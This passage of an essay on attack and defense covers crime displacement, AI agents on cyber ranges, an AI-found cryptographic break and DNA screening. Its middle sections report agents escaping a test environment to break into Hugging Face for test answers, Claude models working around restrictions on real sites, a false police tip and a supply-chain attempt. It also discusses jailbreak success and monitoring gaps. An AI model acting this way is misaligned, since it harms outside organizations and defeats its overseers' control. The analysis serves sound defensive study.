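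The arithmetic also holds only if the barriers are separate. If one administrator's password opens all three, the defender has a single barrier, and one attempt in 10 will get through.

### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Developers often test a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether a change has made an old weakness worse. But it measures only the share of those attacks that the defense stops, and its designers may have had them in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defense and revises the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defenses for language models that had stopped nearly everything in their original tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

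In a later benchmark, *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had AI attackers try to manipulate AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first try, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could see the agents' earlier replies.

These figures don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of trying again. Without any learning, fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. The defending agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so they couldn't notice repeated testing. Even with these advantages, the attackers failed in more than 80% of cases.

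Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 8.3% of cases overall and attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, a difference too small to rank them. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. For an attacker who can choose the scenario, that 60% matters more than the average. Jain and colleagues also found that three different AI attackers together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A defender who tests with only one attacker may therefore miss more than half of the attacks that several would find.

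### What hijackers did after metal detectors

Researchers have studied substitution in human attackers for decades, and terrorism provides the clearest example. US airports began using metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model treats the kinds of attack as linked series and estimates how each shifted when a new policy began, so it can detect one kind of attack rising as another falls.

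The detectors reduced hijackings, and incidents involving diplomats fell as well, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer sieges and more assassinations in the long run. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that attacks on US diplomats moved outside the embassy grounds, and that kidnappings in the 1970s generally caused more casualties than hijackings did. Protecting one target may therefore have increased the total harm in some cases.

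A review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, the review found that tighter screening led to about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant, which is compatible with complete substitution or with a modest net gain or loss. Four of the five studies used data from 1968–1988, so they are more like several analyses of one episode than independent tests.

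The detectors were still useful. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) found in *Testing a Rational Choice Model* that new hijacking attempts became less likely once detectors and police at checkpoints raised the chance of getting caught. That is a good result for an airline, but a government responsible for everyone's safety also has to count the kidnappings.

Metal detectors also became less effective over time. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers turned to plastic guns and bottles of liquid they said was flammable. It had taken the hijackers about five years to find methods the detectors missed. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that defenders have to keep updating their barriers. An AI agent that could search for alternatives in days would leave defenders much less time to do so.

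### Crime that doesn't move

Ordinary crime shifts elsewhere less than the hijacking record might suggest. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. Criminologists use "displacement" for substitution and "diffusion of benefits" for the opposite effect, in which crime also falls outside the protected area. Where displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime the measure had achieved.

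*The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the evaluations contained 572 separate checks for some kind of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies where researchers could calculate the net effect, the measures remained worthwhile on average after accounting for the crime that had moved. A later review, *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, looked at 43 studies of larger areas and again found that displacement was uncommon.

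These numbers probably miss some substitution. Almost half of the 572 checks were for crime moving to another place, which is fairly easy to see on a police map. Only 49 were for a change of tactics, which matters most with an adaptive agent, and displacement appeared in 22% of those. Offenders may also move to another police force's territory, or to crimes that victims seldom report. For example, if a burglar switches to internet fraud, researchers evaluating better door locks will count the drop in burglary as a success.

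Even so, people often don't switch. Many offenders know only a few methods and neighborhoods, and they have limited time to learn others. Someone who steals small items from the local supermarket may not drive across town when the store adds a guard. When Sweden tightened identification requirements for cashing checks, check fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had moved on to other crimes. In London, many women in a street prostitution market gave up the trade after police and street closures disrupted it, because they had chosen it mainly as an easy way to earn money.

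An AI agent has fewer of these limits. It may already know many methods, and neither fear nor travel keeps it from trying an unfamiliar network. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing finds that highly motivated offenders are most likely to switch, and an agent with a fixed task is more like them than like the supermarket thief. Diffusion of benefits would probably shrink as well, because it occurs partly when offenders overestimate how far new protection reaches, and an agent can probe to find exactly where that protection ends.

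The London example suggests one way an agent could stop short. People give up a crime when a legitimate alternative becomes more attractive, and the clinic's assistant also had a legitimate alternative, which was to tell the manager that it lacked access to half the records. Whether an agent takes that option depends on its training and instructions. The displacement studies don't show whether it would, because they covered only people.

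### Whether losing one domain is enough

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that exploiting an existing weakness typically takes less coordination and planning than defending everything. A more sweeping argument builds on this by assuming that a hostile AI system could seize power through any one of computer attacks, engineered disease or manipulation of people. It would then need to succeed in only one of these domains, and excellent defenses in the other two would not help. If there were five such routes, and the defense of each had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one defense would fail 23% of the time. An attacker that chose its best option given the defenses would target the weakest route.

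The logic is sound, but the argument is strongest for harms that a single kind of access alone can cause. An attacker has to find only one route but must pass every layer of defense along it, and most serious harms involve both routes and layers. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a biological attack takes more than information. Defenses in several domains therefore act as layers against a single plan. For harms like this, anyone making the argument has to show that the supposed route can be completed without passing through a well-defended domain.

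Different routes also tend to converge. The old password, the help desk and the billing company's connection all led to the clinic's one server. A limit on how many records can leave that server in an hour would slow the agent even if it came in by a route nobody at the clinic had thought of. Defenses where routes converge are worth more than another improvement to the strongest entrance.

Corsi and colleagues add that the same AI system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. Their paper offers a framework without measurements, and it does not support assuming that weakness in computer security, for example, implies equal weakness in disease control.

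### What probing costs the attacker

The attacker who needed 30 tries to pass three barriers could keep trying because nobody responded to the 27 failures. If one failed try in ten led the defender to discover and remove the attacker, the chance of passing all three barriers first would fall to about 15%. If the defender noticed only one failure in a hundred, the chance would be 77%. Better monitoring can therefore achieve what a fourth barrier could not, provided somebody acts on the alarms.

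The defender also has to keep a removed attacker out, though. An attacker with a 15% chance who can return nine more times under new names, starting over each time, will succeed at least once in about 79% of cases. An agent that runs as many copies may be able to do this, which a burglar caught by the police can't easily do. The defender can respond by learning from each intrusion, so that the tenth attempt meets a better defense than the first.

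Probing also takes time, which matters when the opportunity is short or the target keeps changing. The Coast Guard's random schedules mean an observer has to watch longer before any pattern becomes clear. An attacker can save some of this time by practicing elsewhere. Anyone can install a copy of widely used software and test it in private, where the eventual victim will see no traces. The clinic's settings, its staff and their habits are harder to copy, so an agent has to learn about those on the spot.

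Some attacks cannot be practiced on the real target. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, may lose its value once defenders notice it being used and fix it. An attacker who tries to disable a power plant's main pump and all its backups at the same moment reveals the plan if only half of it works. The attacker might rehearse each part on a copy of the plant's software, but the first full trial would be the attack itself, and the copy could not reproduce how the operators on duty would react.

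## AI agents against computer defenses

Researchers test AI models' hacking ability largely on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with no staff, so they rarely see how a victim's staff would react. In April 2026, the best model took over a small, weakly defended range in three of ten attempts. By December, two models had taken over a hardened range in every completed run. During those months, agents also broke into real systems, where the victims could respond.

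### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, builds some of the most demanding ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attacker must complete 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

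AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks if somebody had already given it access. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms elsewhere. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt revealed little about its skill with the equipment. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. A higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

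AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software monitors the machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that, unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted way in.

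The models started from a computer that was connected to the network but had no account on it. AISI told them to obtain the password data of the research systems' main administrator and gave them no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The table also includes results for a later version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5, from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

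| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
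| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that failed in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so these twelve successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the people who built the range had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

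Unlike their predecessors, the models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It makes an attacker adaptive, and it matters more for the value of present defenses than any single flaw the models found, because AISI can repair a flaw.

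GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In Florêncio and Herley's model of crime for profit, an attack has to bring in more than it costs. At $168 per attempt, an attack with a 1% chance of success would be profitable on average if the stolen secrets were worth more than $16,800. That figure excludes the cost of reaching the network and selling the secrets, but it is low enough that many companies could no longer assume that attacking them would be unprofitable.

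### What the Zero Energy test left out

AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions of these models from helping with attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives some idea of how well such safeguards work. In the company's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten tries. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky users, so an attacker might lose the account before the tenth try.

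Such safeguards don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model and removes its restrictions. According to AISI, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, between March and June 2027. Developers can also switch off safeguards on their own models for testing, and OpenAI had reduced them on the models that attacked Hugging Face in July.

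The range had no security staff or AI system to respond to intruders. A real team would have had most of a day to interrupt a typical run, but it might not have noticed the intrusion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent its own human testers to break into two critical infrastructure organizations, and they gained broad control of the networks at both. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that only one of the two security teams detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organizations are a tiny sample, but they suggest that Zero Energy's lack of defenders was less artificial than it sounds.

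A misconfigured router in AISI's test also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore weak evidence of how strong the outermost layer was. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login secrets, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates.

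Other simplifications made the network harder to attack than a typical office's. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems, and all its machines were on site, whereas most organizations depend on cloud services for logins. It also had no equivalent of the help desk and billing company that the clinic's assistant tried. AISI also expects that agents could do better with better supporting software, larger budgets or a human steering them.

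OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest risk level, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either create working zero-day attacks of every severity on many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability. In a blog post responding to the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC describes progress in AI as changing the risk calculation for every organization.

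### Real software and the targets that held

Better evidence on the search for new flaws comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Its FrontierCyber tests use current commercial and open-source products with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on the Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra's better result on Hard than on Medium suggests the predictions were rough. Still, neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite.

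Along the way, Astra found several zero-days that skilled people had missed in widely used software. One, in an open-source database, let the model run commands on the server with the database's privileges. Another was in a common browser. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines whatever a web page runs. The sandbox would still have protected an ordinary user unless the attacker had a second flaw to get past it. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way for an app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

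Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The contrast with Zero Energy is probably due to the number of possible routes. A network contains many connected products, and an attacker needs only one combination that leads to the goal. A single well-hardened product gives an attacker much less to combine. Defenders who control a whole network can reduce the number of connections, but they usually can't harden every product.

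Another of Irregular's results is more encouraging for defenders. In a set of narrower tasks, Astra succeeded every time at attacking networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it averaged only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If that holds elsewhere, breaking in has become much easier for AI agents but avoiding detection has not, so spending on monitoring loses less of its value than spending on barriers alone.

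### A shortcut in cryptography

An AI agent that can't steal the key would need a mathematical shortcut to break encryption or forge a digital signature. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 28, 2026) reports one such shortcut. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check, for example, that a software update comes from its maker. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

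The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so for a scheme with 128 bits of strength, halving the bits cuts the number of guesses from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. At a billion billion guesses a second, the time needed falls from ten trillion years to about 18 seconds. A real attack needs more work per guess, but the defender could not plausibly make up such a difference with extra hardware.

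HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so the main loss was their own work. A similar flaw in a scheme already in use would be much worse, because every device and service that relied on it would need a new scheme, and some devices never receive updates.

That possibility became a political question in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the US government about weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency wanted the companies to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Their December 5 reply, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses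 posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The HAWK attack supports her argument, since one researcher and a model produced it in less than three days of the model's time. Secrecy gives the owners of vulnerable systems a head start only if somebody tells them what to replace, and that head start lasts only until another group uses a model to find the same shortcut.

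### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets published by other people. In July 2026, its staff responded to an intrusion that an AI agent carried out from start to finish without a human operator. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* described it as one of the first documented cases of its kind. The agent got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, stole credentials and used them to move into several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

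The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for Hugging Face's services, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. On July 16, when it published the disclosure, the company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data.

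The company's later technical timeline, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. Over the whole attack, they averaged nearly three actions a minute, day and night. A person could match that rate for an hour or so, but the agents kept it up for more than four days, including a weekend when the staff had gone home.

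Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face observed that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace the failed ones faster. Hijackers looking for a way around metal detectors switched methods far more slowly.

The failures should also have given the defenders many chances to stop the agents. If more than half the actions failed, there were at least 8,800 failures. If each failure had carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the agents removed, the agents would have had about a 1-in-6,700 chance of lasting that long. Some of the failures happened where Hugging Face couldn't see them, but the figure still suggests that ordinary monitoring lets a great deal of probing pass without a response.

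Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts security alerts from everyday noise. A connection between several alerts exposed the agents, but only after they had spent most or all of the weekend inside, since the company dates its detection to the week of the disclosure. It later made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that some alerts had not been handled until Monday.

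Hugging Face used AI agents to investigate the intrusion in hours instead of the days it would normally have needed. The agents worked through the whole log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated the real damage from decoys. Speed matters because defenders can't be confident they have shut an intruder out until they know which credentials it holds.

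The repairs were conventional. The company closed the original way in, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It could do all this without knowing whose agents they were or what their goal was, and a revoked credential stops working however skilled the attacker is.

### When the models refused to help

Hugging Face's staff first sent the evidence to hosted models, which run on their developers' servers. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face had not anticipated this, and it nearly stalled the investigation. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

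Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Running it locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, within the company.

Narayanan and Kapoor used phishing emails to describe this problem, but here a model's inability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones worked against the victim. The attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards, while the people trying to remove them faced the full set. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other organizations to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an incident.

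That advice suits an AI company better than a clinic, which is unlikely to have the hardware or anyone trained to use it. Providers could instead give verified investigators access to less restricted models, but criminals would then have a strong reason to steal or fake those accounts. Restricting open-weight models could also hurt defenders. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at about the time of this episode. If Hugging Face had been subject to such a ban, it would have lost the model it fell back on, though attackers can use the same model.

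### Agents that nobody had aimed at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company that day about possible effects of the breach, not knowing that its own models had caused it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI traced an attack on its internal systems on July 19 and began revoking credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found during this work, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realized only then, 11 days after the incident began, that both companies were investigating the same one.

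OpenAI announced its models' connection to the Hugging Face breach on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. The models had exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's shared research infrastructure to escape a test environment meant to keep them off the internet.

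While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, the agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. On the way, they broke into accounts on four public services and used an unsecured system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base. They were fairly careful about damage. According to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical account, they issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the effect.

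This incident resembles the case of the clinic's assistant, but on a much larger scale. Because the agents had no buyer for the data and no grudge against the victim, it is solid evidence that an adaptive agent can act against an outside organization without anyone intending it.

The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about an agent that seeks power. These agents were cheating on a test and needed only a set of answers. Many of their actions achieved nothing, which suggests they were also poorly coordinated. An agent seeking lasting control might have hidden copies of itself, erased logs or waited months before doing anything noticeable, and Hugging Face's defenses have not faced that. The defenses did detect and remove these agents, after a delay of days and without help from the developer.

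OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products, which were not in use on the models involved, would have detected the activity as unsafe. This conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging its own tools and can't rerun the incident. Still, the July models got as far as they did partly because OpenAI watched its research systems less closely than its products. In August, OpenAI said that monitors now check Astra for risky actions in every setting where the model works as an agent, including training and evaluation, and can trigger a security response that interrupts it.

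### Other unintended actions

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. In a separate incident, agents in a routine AISI test took sustained action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other organizations depend on.

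These incidents all happened during evaluations. Evaluators ask models to attack systems, often with safeguards off, so their agents are more likely than most to reach systems they shouldn't. The rate in tests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in an office. But evaluators still missed some of these incidents, even though they have more reason than anyone to expect them.

On October 9, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, both in tests and while working for its staff. In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

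In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so a simple filter not designed for AI agents contained the harm. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

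The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip itself. The intruder at Hugging Face produced thousands of strange events and still stayed in its systems for days. A false tip is one form among many submitted to a website, and nothing about it looks like an attack. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent those two months on a lead that no person had supplied. Submitting the tip required no hacking skill, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Stronger access controls would not have prevented it, since a tip line has to accept messages from strangers.

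### Criminals with the same tools

People have also begun using agents against real targets more often. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at a record rate but that attacks had not risen comparably. By November 24, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using agent software designed for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

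None of the exploited weaknesses were new. The NCSC believes that established security practices still work but that organizations that neglect them have less room for error. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the basic approach to defense remains valid, at least against the agents criminals were using in the autumn of 2026. Those agents were less capable than the ones AISI tested in November, but they still make it riskier for security teams to postpone fixing known flaws.

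## Defenses against engineered disease

A medical clinic can try to keep infection out of its waiting room by asking arriving patients about fever and coughing, but this works only for diseases with those symptoms. The clinic can also bring in more outside air, which dilutes any airborne germ, including one that no doctor has seen before. Ventilation is a form of passive protection, a measure that works without identifying the attacker or the plan, so an attacker gains little against it by inventing something unfamiliar.

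The safeguards AI developers build into their models sometimes fail in biology, as they do in computer security. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had used its models in ways that got around these safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. These users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. Someone who did intend harm would still need DNA, skill and a laboratory.

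### How suppliers check DNA orders

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

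The software compares each order with a database of known sequences of concern. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that inclusion in these databases mostly depends on the organism a sequence comes from. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. Otherwise, the company can clear it. Companies may separately check who the customer is.

This method can flag harmless sequences that come from a listed organism, and it can miss dangerous ones that resemble nothing on the list. False alarms are common. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, in which, on average, 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a sequence of concern. A company could catch more threats by flagging more orders, but every alarm takes staff time and delays a customer who is almost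 certainly honest.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Genes carry the instructions for proteins, and AI design tools can now change a protein's building blocks while trying to preserve its function. Software that screens for resemblance to known dangerous proteins may therefore miss a redesigned one. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this risk in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Microsoft's summary of the research says thousands got through.

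The test ran entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the variants would have worked. The Congressional Research Service points out that somebody has to make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it does anything.

The researchers and the screening companies then updated the software and deployed it. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the update raised the detection rate to 97% for the variants that matter, those more likely to have kept their original function. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group gave four updated tools a harder test. Two passed it unchanged, and the other two improved after upgrades.

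Defenders found this gap themselves and narrowed it, which is a good record for a defense that has to recognize threats. But the 97% applies to only one set of variants, and an adaptive attacker would study the updated software. The software also has a more basic limit because it looks for proteins already known to be dangerous, as an expert explained in a comment published by the Science Media Centre. Nobody can yet reliably predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous.

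An attacker's attempts are also more exposed here than on a computer network, because each order leaves a name, a payment and a record. Suppose screening software misses 3% of dangerous orders, and investigators follow up half of the orders it flags and stop the buyer. A buyer who kept trying would have only about a 6% chance of succeeding before being stopped. If nobody followed up, the same buyer would eventually succeed. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as further improving the software.

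### The new American rules

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and RNA and for benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. The synthesizers will generally have to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorized.

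To qualify, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the software and the suppliers with mock attacks instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

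It does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both markets may screen everyone, but NTI notes that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials made a similar demand in June in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which GEN published.

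Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

Partial screening protects less against an adaptive buyer than the percentages suggest. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030, and another of having 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being screened, but one who knows which suppliers are lax can avoid screening entirely. For that reason, another goal is to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers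 might let an order through. This works only while attackers lack that information, a limitation that a rule covering every supplier would not have.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

An attacker who has the materials still needs practice at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI can substitute for that practice. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that modeled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

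Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range is 0.74 to 2.62.

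So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result rules out a dramatic effect from those models for those participants, but not a moderate one.

Some of the problems that held people back may not recur with later models. The 2025 models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, and 40% of the people who had AI never showed it a picture of their work. Other problems had more to do with manual skill than with information, and better models will take longer to fix those. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to put into words.

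The trial was also easier than a real project by a lone novice would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But every participant was a beginner, and an AI agent directing the work itself would have no reason to hire beginners.

### What an agent without hands would need

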